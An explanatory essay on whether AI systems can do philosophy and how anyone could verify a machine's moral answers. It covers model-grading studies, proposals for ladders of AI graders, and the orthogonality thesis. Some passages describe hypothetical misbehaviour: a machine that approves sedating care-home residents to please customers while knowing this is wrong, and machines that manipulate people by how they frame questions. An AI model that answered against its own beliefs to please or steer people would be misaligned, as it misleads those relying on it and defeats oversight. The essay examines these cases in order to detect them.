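- *Overall:* how good it is, all things considered.

One position in the dataset is an argument for approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. Part of the argument is that voters can be honest and don't have to think strategically. In one critique, Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote would be for both A and B. But if she is sure that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, she should vote only for A. Four raters gave this critique at least 0.96 for correctness, but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall. They considered honest voting only moderately central to the case for approval voting, and they disagreed about how badly the example damaged it.

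To test language models, Cooper and colleagues had them score the critiques too. They then compared how each model and Emery Cooper, who had rated nearly all the critiques, ranked pairs of critiques of the same position. If the model put a pair in the same order as she did, its loss was 0. If it reversed the order, its loss was the difference between her two scores, and if it gave a tie, half that difference. So a model loses only 0.02 for reversing critiques that she scored 0.45 and 0.43, but it loses a full point for preferring one that she scored 0 to one that she scored 1. These are some of the average losses:

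| Model | Version from | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.148 |
| Random ranking | | 0.173 |

GPT-5's loss was less than half that of random ranking, though the differences among the top models are too small to say for certain which was best. Newer and larger models generally did better. Cooper and colleagues had worried that this pattern might not appear, because companies train models to please users and to accept conventional views, neither of which helps in philosophy.

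### Longer reasoning did not usually help

One of Claude Opus 4's worst mistakes was its score for a critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. According to the critique, the premise about what she believes contains an "ought". The human raters had scored the critique at or near zero, but the model gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

Opus 4 noted that the premise was "grammatically descriptive" but added that it "smuggles in normative content". The first point was enough to reject the critique, but Opus 4 accepted the critique anyway. Cooper and colleagues say such failures are fairly typical, with the model reaching a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Including examples in the prompt encouraged models to reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these failures but not all.

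Models mostly did no better when they wrote out a reasoning trace first, though we might expect them to if the trouble were too little thought. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and most of the differences were small compared with the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train models to reason mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over. This would fit with *To CoT or not to CoT*, which had earlier found that writing out steps made almost no difference to accuracy on a broad set of exam questions unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

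If companies have improved models' reasoning largely by rewarding answers they can check, AI's success in mathematics may be slow to spread to philosophy, where nobody can check the answers. But GPT-5 also did better than older models on these philosophical arguments, so something about newer models helped.

### How close are the models to people?

People also disagreed with Cooper. The researchers measured how much using another measure, a loss that averages the differences over all the scales. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his scores had a loss of 0.139 against hers, and GPT-5's had a loss of 0.208. Comparisons with two other raters gave similar results. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the best models "are beginning to get close to expert performance".

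The paper also tested whether discussion reduces disagreement. Up to six raters scored 52 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a score only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. By the end, only three large disagreements remained. On one critique, the raters agreed closely about the strength of the argument while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was right. This is good evidence that rating arguments is less subjective than rating conclusions, at least among people with similar training. However, four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and other philosophers might have converged less.

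A model might also score well without following the arguments, because it could pick out many of the good critiques by their style. In this dataset, long critiques in the researchers' own style are almost always strong, and AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak.

Other research suggests that style can also mislead an AI judge badly. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI systems. An AI judge from the Qwen family was moderately good at telling whether a review covered the expected papers. But when it judged overall usefulness, it gave the human reviews a rating of 310 and those by GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490, on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player that far ahead would win practically every game. The judge seems to have treated fluent, machine-like prose as a sign of quality. This was a single uncalibrated judge, and literature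 reviews aren't philosophy, but a philosopher who asks one AI system to grade another's essay should expect the same risk.

Cooper and colleagues finished their paper in September 2025 and posted it in July 2026. GPT-5 was the newest model they tested, and companies have since released stronger ones. The results are therefore better evidence of how performance varies with the model and the method than of how good the best models are now.

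### Philosophers grade the answers

Researchers have also compared philosophical writing by people and models. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) summarises an early test in which experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to tell his answers from those of a version of GPT-3 trained on his work. For each question, they saw one answer by Dennett and four by the model, and they picked Dennett's about half the time. That is well above the one in five expected from guessing, but lower than the researchers had predicted.

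In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students in China for three years. Every year the participants proposed questions they thought would best distinguish a person from a machine. Eleven other philosophers, all with doctorates, each answered one of the questions, and a language model answered all of them. The participants then graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, using six standards they had drawn up together.

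| Year | Model | Average for AI | Average for philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model's answers scored higher on every standard, including argumentative rigour and philosophical depth. The lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6).

The same participants also gave interviews. In 2023 one called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most had accepted it as a useful assistant, for example for sorting through definitions of the sublime. But in 2025, when the model's scores were highest, they were most insistent that it could not really do philosophy. One, who had challenged its argument about free will, complained that it only repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. Another said that it has no life in the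 world and therefore "no real philosophical problems".

The complaint about free will may be consistent with the grades, because the participants graded single answers, and a model that writes a good answer may still be bad at defending it. The grades for originality are harder to reconcile with the claim that only people can be original. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, discusses a later version of the study, which describes the mismatch as a failure to update beliefs as the system improves. He mentions the cynical explanation that the participants were moving the goalposts. The researchers prefer to say that working with AI made the participants reconsider what philosophy is. Weinberg suspects there is some truth in both.

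The grades are weaker evidence than they look. The few graders included undergraduates as well as professors, and some dropped out. The researchers reported averages but no statistical tests, and described their analysis as ongoing. Each philosopher answered only one question, perhaps quickly and perhaps outside their own field. The philosophers' average also rose from 3.45 to 3.91, although the same people were writing, so either the questions had become easier or the graders more generous. The gap between AI and philosophers in each year is therefore more informative than the rise in the AI's score.

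The study shows, at most, that by 2025 a language model could answer a philosophical question well enough that philosophers rated its answer above a colleague's short one. It doesn't show that the answers were true. The graders marked accuracy, but on a question like whether the will is free, they could check whether an answer described Kant correctly but not whether Kant was right.

Blind grading also removes information that readers normally use. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, which Daily Nous published in July 2026, points out that when a human expert writes a text, that is itself evidence that the view is worth considering. Readers need such evidence to choose what to read, because there are far more papers than they can study carefully. If AI's work becomes reliably good, the fact that a particular system wrote a paper might also become a reason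 to read it.

### Tools for philosophers

Supporters of AI in philosophy don't all want a machine that replaces philosophers. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, compared AI to writing. If every book and article vanished overnight, philosophers would be much worse off, and they thought that AI tools could make a difference of similar size. They described six kinds:

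- *Recommendation* tools find relevant papers, ideas and objections.
- *Synthesis* tools summarise what others have written.
- *Systematising* tools show how one position supports or undermines another.
- *Simulation* tools reply as a particular philosopher might, such as Philippa Foot.
- *Formalising* tools translate ordinary sentences into logic.
- *Reasoning* tools work out what follows from a set of claims.

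They argued that philosophers with such tools would find more errors and better alternatives, and would therefore be more likely to reach true views, which is what they take progress in philosophy to be. Finding errors plausibly helps, but their example of a reasoning tool shows its limits. The tool is given two claims, that there could be a physical duplicate of me that is not conscious, and that if so, a certain theory of the mind is false. It derives that the theory is false. Philosophers already knew that this followed, but have disagreed for decades about whether such a duplicate is possible.

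Clay and Ontiveros left out machines that do philosophy themselves because they thought these were further off. Clay now says they were not optimistic enough. Their prototype, Pensatura, coordinates AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It records every argument's premises separately from the claim about how they support the conclusion, so a later task can attack either. It also records rival interpretations of an author and distinguishes an improved argument from what the author actually said. It uses Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, for arguments it has translated into logic.

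This design is sensible because it separates questions that computers handle very differently. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows, but other parts of the system have to judge whether the premises are plausible and whether the formal version captures what the author meant. Opus 4 went wrong on these two tasks. The translation can matter a great deal, as it does with Gewirth's argument, because a whole argument may depend on a premise that is easy to miss in prose.

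For now, Pensatura works on philosophical questions about AI research. Clay reports that it already uses about two billion tokens a day, and he expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March. These figures don't measure the quality of its work, and everything known about the prototype comes from its developers. Clay has asked philosophers to help work out what would count as success for such a system. Weinberg, who introduced the post on Daily Nous, called the project an interesting experiment, but he doubted its conception of philosophy as producing answers and worried about what it might one day replace.

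### Will AI drive philosophy, or map it?

Strohmaier makes a broader case for AI-driven philosophy. He grants that models often write atrocious papers that don't separate important details from trivial ones, and that they tend to dwell on minor technical points. He thinks these faults matter little because the research he has in mind doesn't require good prose or great leaps of imagination.

Strohmaier starts from the premise that philosophical questions depend closely on each other. To answer a question about what exists, a philosopher may have to consider how words refer, how people know things, and some physics. Nobody can follow all these debates. AI systems could search all of them for relevant claims, translate published theories into logic, and test them against enormous numbers of possible counterexamples. AI has already disproved an old conjecture in geometry and found a new way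 to multiply certain matrices. Strohmaier thinks this limited kind of ingenuity is enough for philosophical work too. Since there are always more counterexamples to try, spending more on computers would improve the results, and philosophy would become a "capital-intensive discipline".

The discovery about Gödel's premises refuted one version of an argument but left the problem unsolved, so it doesn't really contradict his concession that there is no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem. It is still a good example of what he has in mind, since he expects the most from fields such as decision theory and axiomatic metaphysics, where a computer can verify results. In other fields, he hopes AI will help establish which positions people could hold in a rational equilibrium.

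For moral questions, the relevant hope is the second, more modest one. Suppose an AI system tests a theory about whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. It could list hundreds of cases in which the theory gives a surprising verdict. But a surprising verdict counts against the theory only if it is wrong, and whoever uses the list has to decide that for each case. A counterexample in mathematics refutes a conjecture without any such moral judgment. Some moral theories may turn out to be inconsistent, and a computer could refute those outright. If several consistent theories remain, more computing power won't by itself show which one is true.

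In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Noichl doubted that language models like those then available would produce philosophy good and original enough to interest people. When he had several models debate each other, they mostly repeated commonplaces. But models could already do moderately complex language tasks thousands of times over, so he proposed using them to map philosophical debates.

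In a pilot study, Noichl collected 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI. One program picked out likely names of positions and arguments. GPT-4o then recorded which ones each paper discussed, how the paper defined them, and how far it supported or opposed them on a scale from −1 to 1. This produced 6,059 distinct positions. Noichl then mapped the papers so that those on the same subject were close together but opposing camps formed separate groups. Defenders and critics of the Chinese room, John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, ended up in neighbouring clusters. Noichl admits that the method needs more work, but the map gave a sensible picture of the field.

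Noichl was careful not to predict what AI would never do, and his essay shows why. He had complained that models couldn't reliably say which European countries start with a "Q". A few weeks later, he gave the essay to a newer model to check for typos, and it pointed out that no European country does.

In *Filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, a commentary for Estonian radio, Laas describes Louis Vervoort's view that philosophers should map the existing solutions to a problem and then build a consistent theory that solves as many related problems as possible. A theory of causation, for example, should fit both science and the intuition that people are responsible for what they freely do. According to Laas, Vervoort thinks that language models already map debates very well and will do more and more of the theory-building. Laas leaves open whether the models could produce anything that goes beyond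 their training data, such as a new school of philosophy.

The evidence so far supports the claim about mapping much better than the claim about theories. A map of the debate over animal ethics could show a student which objections nobody has answered, and might reveal that two camps share a premise neither has defended. But the map would only describe the debate, and counting the papers on each side would not show which side is right.

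The AI Philosophy Competition, which closed to entries on 31 October, should provide more evidence of how well AI can write philosophy when its results come out at the end of January 2027. Each entrant could submit up to three essays, with a report explaining how the AI produced them and what guidance people gave. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the best essays, and another $5,000 for creative methods. The reports may be as useful as the essays, because they could show whether the good essays came from a simple request or from someone who threw away many drafts. In the second case, a person who could recognise good philosophy was still doing an important part of the work.

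## How could anyone tell that a machine's moral answer is right?

Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true without being able to follow its proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October come with a proof that the proof assistant Lean can check. Mathematicians who trust Lean only have to make sure that the proof is of the right statement.

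Lean can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. For example, nobody has published an accepted proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "some" instead of "every", Lean would accept the one-line proof that 4 is 2 plus 2. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking the match is manageable for an expert.

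Human readers have to check the other results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in one of them, and has revised 14 others. Some papers are barely readable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of problems for which the model wrote a Lean proof of every argument.

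Three manuscripts were refuted within a day because everyone agrees that a wrong sign is an error. Philosophers have rarely, if ever, given up a moral theory that quickly. A proof assistant is little help because it checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and most moral disagreements are about the premises themselves. Philosophers also can't test a moral answer by waiting to see what happens, as they could with a weather forecast.

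### McGrath's problem

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, has raised this problem about human moral experts. People can tell a good weather forecaster from a bad one without knowing any meteorology, because they can count how often it rained when she predicted rain. To score a supposed moral expert in the same way, they would already need to know the right answers to the questions they put to her, in which case they wouldn't need her. The same argument applies to a machine.

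People are very confident of some moral answers, so they could at least test a machine on those. Suppose two machines, one reasoning as a strict utilitarian and the other as a Kantian, correctly answer 1,000 easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. Asked whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five, the utilitarian machine says yes and the Kantian one says no. If the question has a right answer, one of them is wrong, and their perfect scores do not show which. Easy questions can expose a terrible adviser, but they cannot show whether a machine is right about the hard questions people want help with.

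A historical test would be more demanding. Developers could train a model only on texts from before 1700, when few writers condemned slavery outright, and see whether it came to condemn slavery after a lot of reflection. If it anticipated several changes of this kind, people would have some reason to listen when it disagreed with them today. However, these results would count as successes only if the changes were improvements, which people judge by their current values. Carlsmith says that people can learn how ethical thinking changes and where a consensus forms, but that whether the consensus is right is a different question.

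### A ladder of graders

The essay *Can AI do philosophy?*, which Bentham’s Bulldog wrote for the research group Forethought, contains two proposals for getting round the problem. One relies on the observation that it is easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it. Few philosophers could have written the work of Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last fifty years, but many can see how good it is. The plan is roughly as follows:

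1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the graders favour.
2. Developers use the grades to produce systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than most of the graders.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The plan assumes that every generation can recognise philosophy slightly better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this might stop being true. In chess, a weak player often can't tell why a grandmaster's move is good until she sees who wins, and moral arguments have no equivalent of winning. Small mistakes could also add up. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of picking a successor that is better, the chance that the first ten all do so is about 60 per cent. A later generation might correct the mistake, but only if it can still tell that something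 went wrong.

The plan also assumes that better reasoning leads closer to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the plan could lead to either view. Cooper and colleagues' raters once agreed closely about an argument's strength while disagreeing about its conclusion, so high ratings for arguments may not favour either view.

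Graders could take the conclusions into account. The essay allows this in extreme cases, since someone who concludes that the Earth is flat must have reasoned badly. It is much less clear which moral conclusions are wrong enough to show bad reasoning. If graders mark a system down for approving of the surgeon, they pass their own view up the ladder. But if they ignore its conclusion, a system that argues very well for something terrible could reach the top.

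Bentham's Bulldog replies that if philosophical skill were purely formal, people could not know as much philosophy as they do. For example, average utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing, is consistent, yet philosophers plausibly know that it is false. It implies that if everyone alive were in agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement. Most people find this absurd, but graders without this intuition about value would see nothing wrong with the theory. So the ladder needs graders who start with good moral intuitions as well as good standards of argument, and nobody can check for good moral intuitions without relying on their own.

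### Trusting what works elsewhere

The other proposal comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI. He would replace the judgment of graders with a test that has a ground truth:

1. Developers train several extremely capable AI systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules about how to form beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another prefers simple general principles.
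2. They test the systems on questions with answers that people can check, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. They ask the most successful systems the questions that nobody can check, and trust the answers.

Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan. It assumes that the methods that work best where people can check the answers also work best where they can't. This assumption has some merit, because a system that ignores counterevidence or makes mistakes with probabilities will do badly at forecasting, and the same faults would also damage its moral reasoning.

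Some differences that matter in ethics may not affect the test results. Suppose two systems reason identically, except that one starts from the intuition that the suffering of fish matters and the other from the intuition that it doesn't. Both can predict equally well how fish behave, what people will pay for them and how governments will regulate fishing. The two systems would give different answers about whether angling is wrong, even though they would get the same score on every question that anyone could check.

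Even a difference that affects the scores might not carry over to moral questions. Simple theories have done very well in physics, so a system that favours them might score best on the test. It might then conclude that the surgeon should kill the patient, because "maximise total wellbeing" is a simpler principle than any that forbids it. This conclusion would be reasonable if moral truths were as simple as physical laws tend to be, but the test gives no evidence that they are. Skills don't always carry over in present models either. Reasoning traces help them much more with mathematics than with judging philosophical arguments.

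Bentham's Bulldog recognises that the right answer may depend on the right starting intuitions, but suggests that highly intelligent systems would have better ones than people do. For example, people often care little more about a disaster that kills a million than about one that kills a thousand, because they can't picture either number. A machine need not have this weakness. Most people would agree that it is a weakness, but not everyone accepts that numbers matter in this way. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one stranger or five has no duty to save the five just because there are more of them. Anyone who calls indifference to numbers a bias has to reject Taurek's view, and rejecting it is a moral judgment.

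The essay's defence of this test is that if success in every checkable field is not enough, it is hard to see how anyone could ever be assured that an AI had got philosophy right. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the test provides this assurance, and people would have to live without it.

The "maybe 60% odds" in the same essay are a personal judgment about what is possible in principle, not an estimate of the chance that one of these plans will work. People might build an AI with the right answers and be unable to tell it from one with the wrong answers. Bentham's Bulldog also makes the more modest claim that AI will probably be closer to the right answers than humans are, even if it does not reach them. People could partly assess this claim without knowing the answers, by checking whether a machine has more of the relevant facts than they do and less to gain from a particular verdict.

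### What agreement among machines would show

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several different models and trusting them where they agree. If the models were finding the truth, one would expect them to reach the same answers. How strong this evidence is depends on why they agree.

Suppose a model is three times as likely to endorse a moral view if the view is true as if it is false. For example, it might endorse 60 per cent of true views and 20 per cent of false ones. Its endorsement then triples the odds that a view is true. If five such models endorse the view independently, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. A view with a 10 per cent chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. After five independent endorsements, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent.

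But suppose the five models share one source of error, so that if one is wrong about the view, all are. The first endorsement still multiplies the odds by 3, but the other four add nothing, because anyone who knew the first answer could have predicted them. The odds rise only to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent.

People usually won't know for certain whether the models are independent. If *q* is the chance that all five get their answer from a shared source, and otherwise they are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds by

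(0.6*q* + 0.6⁵(1−*q*)) / (0.2*q* + 0.2⁵(1−*q*))

| Chance of a shared source | Agreement multiplies the odds by | A view that was 10% likely becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 | 96% likely |
| 1% | 36 | 80% likely |
| 10% | 6.4 | 42% likely |
| 100% | 3 | 25% likely |

Even a small chance that the models' answers share a source makes their agreement much weaker evidence that they are right. Five independent models would all endorse a given false view only about one time in 3,000, so if five models do all endorse one, a shared source is a much more likely explanation than coincidence.

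There is a fair chance that today's language models agree on moral questions because they were trained alike rather than because they are right. Companies train them on much of the same public text, sometimes including text written by other models, and then adjust them using raters with similar instructions. If five chatbots agree that promises matter, we could have predicted that from the books and websites they were all trained on. Giving the models different epistemic constitutions, or rules for forming beliefs, would make their methods more independent, but their intuitions would still come from the same text. Agreement between models trained separately on, say, medieval Arabic and classical Chinese texts would be better evidence, though humans wrote both sets of texts and may have shared the same inherited biases.

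Agreement among models is more informative when their shared training text cannot easily explain it. If nearly every writer in the training data approved of some practice, and five models all reached the opposite conclusion by different reasoning, they did not simply copy the answer. They might still share a mistaken premise.

The number 3 also needs support. To know that a model is more likely to endorse a moral view if the view is true, people would need a record of how often the model was right, and McGrath's problem is that they have no such record. If a model is just as likely to endorse a false view as a true one, the correct number is 1, and agreement among such models does not change the odds, however many of them agree.

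### When values conflict

Developers can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that all true things are connected in a web, and that lies don't fit into it. If so, a model could find errors and fill gaps in its training data by working out what fits with the rest. Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) that this may work for ordinary facts but is much less promising for values.

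On factual questions, Queloz compares a model to a detective. Several witnesses may tell her the same false story, but it will probably conflict eventually with something she has established. A model can also easily fill gaps in its knowledge. If it has learned that Paris is west of Prague, it can infer that Prague is east of Paris, even if its training data never mentions it.

Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams hold that there are many distinct values, which often conflict and can't all be measured on a common scale. Suppose a journalist has a true story that the public needs to hear, but publishing it would ruin the life of a frightened witness. She ought to publish in light of the public's need, and ought not to in light of the harm to him. This conflict gives her no reason to doubt that both considerations matter, whereas a detective who hears two contradictory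 statements should trust both less until she finds out which is wrong. If the journalist publishes, her concern for the witness remains as regret rather than proving mistaken, and she may owe him an apology or practical help.

If pluralists are right, developers who make a model's values consistent by deleting whatever conflicts will delete some truths. Queloz makes this criticism of researchers who extracted norms from a language model and then filtered them for consistency. He prefers models like Kaleido, which lists the values that bear on a situation and scores each for relevance. For a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, it might list honesty and the friend's wellbeing. Such a list can remind people of things they overlooked. But Kaleido's developers admit that the score is closer to predicting whether GPT-4 would bring up a value than whether people would find it relevant. The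 score also doesn't measure how much the value matters.

One reply is that the journalist's two beliefs do not contradict each other. "The public's need counts in favour of publishing" and "the harm to the witness counts against it" can both be true, just as a house can be both cheap and ugly. She would contradict herself only if she believed both that, all things considered, she ought to publish and that, all things considered, she ought not to. A model that gave both of those verdicts on the same case would probably still be making a mistake, unless some moral dilemmas have no solution, so consistency remains a useful test of final verdicts. But this reply does not answer Queloz's point about filling gaps, because a model cannot deduce which consideration matters more in this case from the fact that both matter.

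A model might learn this in other ways, though. Queloz himself points out, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, that people can compare two values without a common scale. If the story were about a politician who wrongly claimed one taxi fare on expenses, hardly anyone would think it justified ruining the witness's life. Judges learn to weigh such considerations by studying many cases, and a model could perhaps do the same. But somebody has to say which cases were decided well, so the model would still need a ground truth.

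Utilitarians would reject Queloz's pluralism. They think that only wellbeing ultimately matters, and that the journalist's conflict is between two ways of promoting it. Queloz presents his conclusion as conditional on pluralism. He defends pluralism partly by arguing that people inherited their values from many unrelated traditions, so it would be strange if those values formed a neat system. A realist can answer that this explains why people's *beliefs* about value don't fit together. People also inherited their beliefs about medicine from unrelated traditions, and nobody infers that the facts about disease are inconsistent.

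Queloz adds that some decisions depend on what matters to the person making them. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting may know every relevant fact about both and still have to work out what is more important to her. Even a well-supported general answer about which career is better would not answer her question.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Even a machine that knew what was right might not act on it or say it. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The exceptions include machines too simple to represent a complicated goal. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have no goal except to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is right, people can't infer from a machine's intelligence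 that it has good aims.

In 2010, David Chalmers described two views of how intelligence relates to morality. On a broadly Humean view, an agent uses reason to work out how to get what it wants, but its ultimate wants don't depend on its intelligence. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On a broadly Kantian view, a fully rational being would also be fully moral. On this view, if intelligence goes together with rationality, machines that became much more intelligent than people would also be much more moral.

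Nobody can check whether the Kantian view is true. If people knew that it was, they could get around McGrath's problem by testing how rational a machine was on questions they can check, and trusting its moral answers if it did well. Suppose an extremely intelligent machine concluded that humans have no right to keep pets. A Kantian could take this as a moral discovery or as a sign that the machine was not fully rational, and she could not tell which it was from the machine's performance in mathematics.

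Bostrom's thesis is compatible with some versions of the Kantian view. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have that skill without whatever else full rationality requires. So even if every fully rational being is moral, developers could build a very capable machine that isn't moral.

Suppose a company that runs care homes asks three machines whether it may sedate residents to save on staff. The first knows this is wrong and says so. The second also knows it is wrong, but approves because its developers rewarded it for pleasing customers. The third approves because it mistakenly believes sedation is fine in this case. The second and third give the same answer for different reasons, which limits what the company can learn from that answer.

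Carlsmith hopes that transparency tools, which help researchers see what is happening inside a model, will let them evaluate how it reasons as well as what it concludes. Such tools might expose the second machine by showing that it represented the practice as wrong while recommending it. Researchers would find no such mismatch in the third. Honesty is easier to test than moral knowledge, at least in principle, because researchers can compare what a machine believes with what it says. A machine that cared only about answering truthfully could still give excellent moral advice, provided that it knew what was right.

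### Truth or human endorsement?

Carlsmith proposes that developers build AI that does "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. AI systems will need it because they will have to apply human concepts to cases that no human has faced. His main example is manipulation. People know that brainwashing is manipulative, but are less sure about an emotional speech. They have no settled view about what would count as manipulation by a machine that can predict exactly how they will respond to anything it tells them.

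The machine can't always ask people. It may be deciding about an exchange with a million different bots that no person could follow, or there may be no time. Asking can also let the machine choose the answer, if it knows that people will approve when it puts the question one way and object when it puts it another way.

Carlsmith deliberately calls this philosophy "human-like" rather than "good" or "correct". He thinks there may be no objectively right way to extend people's moral practices to some new cases. For instance, he is not sure there is one correct way to apply them to medical experiments on pigs. People might still care that a machine extends their practices in *their* way. Teaching it to do so would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. He leaves open that human-like philosophy may also be true in some absolute sense, but the proposal aims at endorsement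 and does not depend on that truth.

A machine's answers are easier to check if it aims at what people would endorse on reflection. That is a descriptive matter, at least once someone has specified who the people are and how they are to reflect. Developers could have a model predict what a group will conclude about pigs after a month of reading and discussion, then hold the discussion and compare. A model with a good record on such tests would have the kind of credentials that McGrath's moral expert lacks. But the record would come from cases that people can understand, and Carlsmith most needs human-like philosophy for cases they can't. The test would also be worthless if the model could influence the discussion.

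A realist will object that the whole group could be wrong. If experimenting on pigs is seriously wrong but humans would approve of it however long they reflected, a machine that did human-like philosophy perfectly would approve of it too. Constructivists may have less to worry about, but they would still have to show that Carlsmith's kind of reflection meets their ideal conditions. Carlsmith also acknowledges that people might reflect in different ways and endorse different philosophies. He takes no strong stand on whose philosophy to use, and treats this as the same problem as deciding whose wishes an AI system should follow.

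Carlsmith thinks people do not need to solve all of this before they build advanced AI. Nobody needs a sophisticated theory to see that a machine should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. He would first build systems that reliably avoid such things, then use them to help with harder questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space. He worries that people will need to address manipulation sooner, because the systems that help with these questions may already be able to manipulate people.

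## Would a correct answer from a machine settle the question for people?

Suppose people had verified that a certain machine was almost always right about moral questions. A woman asks it whether it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens, and it says yes. If "settle" means establishing an answer as correct, this settles the question about as well as she could ask. She might still hesitate to adopt a moral view just because a machine told her to, and her neighbours might not accept it at all. Somebody would still have to decide what egg farmers may do.

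### Taking a moral answer on trust

She would probably not hesitate if she had asked whether hens feel pain. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers why moral questions seem different, and calls a moral claim that comes without reasons *pure moral testimony*. *A plea for moral deference* reports that philosophers have described relying on such testimony as "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

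People may be reluctant to defer on moral questions because reliable advisers are hard to find. Hills thinks this is only part of the explanation. People who refuse to defer worry that the adviser may be wrong, but they also think they ought to make up their own minds, even though they may be wrong too. If so, proof that the machine was reliable would not remove their reluctance.

Hills's own explanation is that morality calls for *moral understanding*, which takes more than true beliefs. To understand why it is wrong to buy the eggs, the woman has to grasp the reason, for example that the hens suffer, and be able to use it. She must be able to:

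- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain this in her own words;
- conclude that it is wrong from the fact that the hens suffer;
- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as pigs in narrow crates;
- give the right reason when she knows only that buying the eggs is wrong;
- give the right reason in the similar case too.

The machine's "yes" gives her none of these abilities. Like swimming, they take practice.

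Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people get new cases right, and partly because it lets them do the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes it right, so Hills denies that his action has moral worth. Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks someone who follows moral advice can act for a good reason, just as a patient does when she takes medicine on her doctor's word. Hills replies that this view makes it hard to say what the adviser has that the person following the advice lacks.

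The case for deferring is clearest when someone's own judgment is poor. The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man called Peter who is committed to opposing sexism but is only good at recognising blatant examples. When women call certain men sexist, he sometimes can't see why. Jones thinks he should take the women's word for it.

High stakes strengthen the case for deferring to the machine, because the person who wants to understand is often not the one harmed by her mistakes. Suppose a doctor must decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and she disagrees with a machine that she knows is more reliable than she is. If she follows her own judgment and is wrong, she may learn from it, but a patient dies.

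Hills accepts that some people should defer. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he can't stop after one shouldn't try to do the same. Similarly, people with bad moral judgment may do better to find a good adviser and follow the advice. So relying on moral testimony is usually less than ideal, but not always wrong. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, grants that testimony provides knowledge at best, but argues that there is no reason to think people would understand more by ignoring it. This seems right, since the woman can stop buying the eggs today and keep asking why she should.

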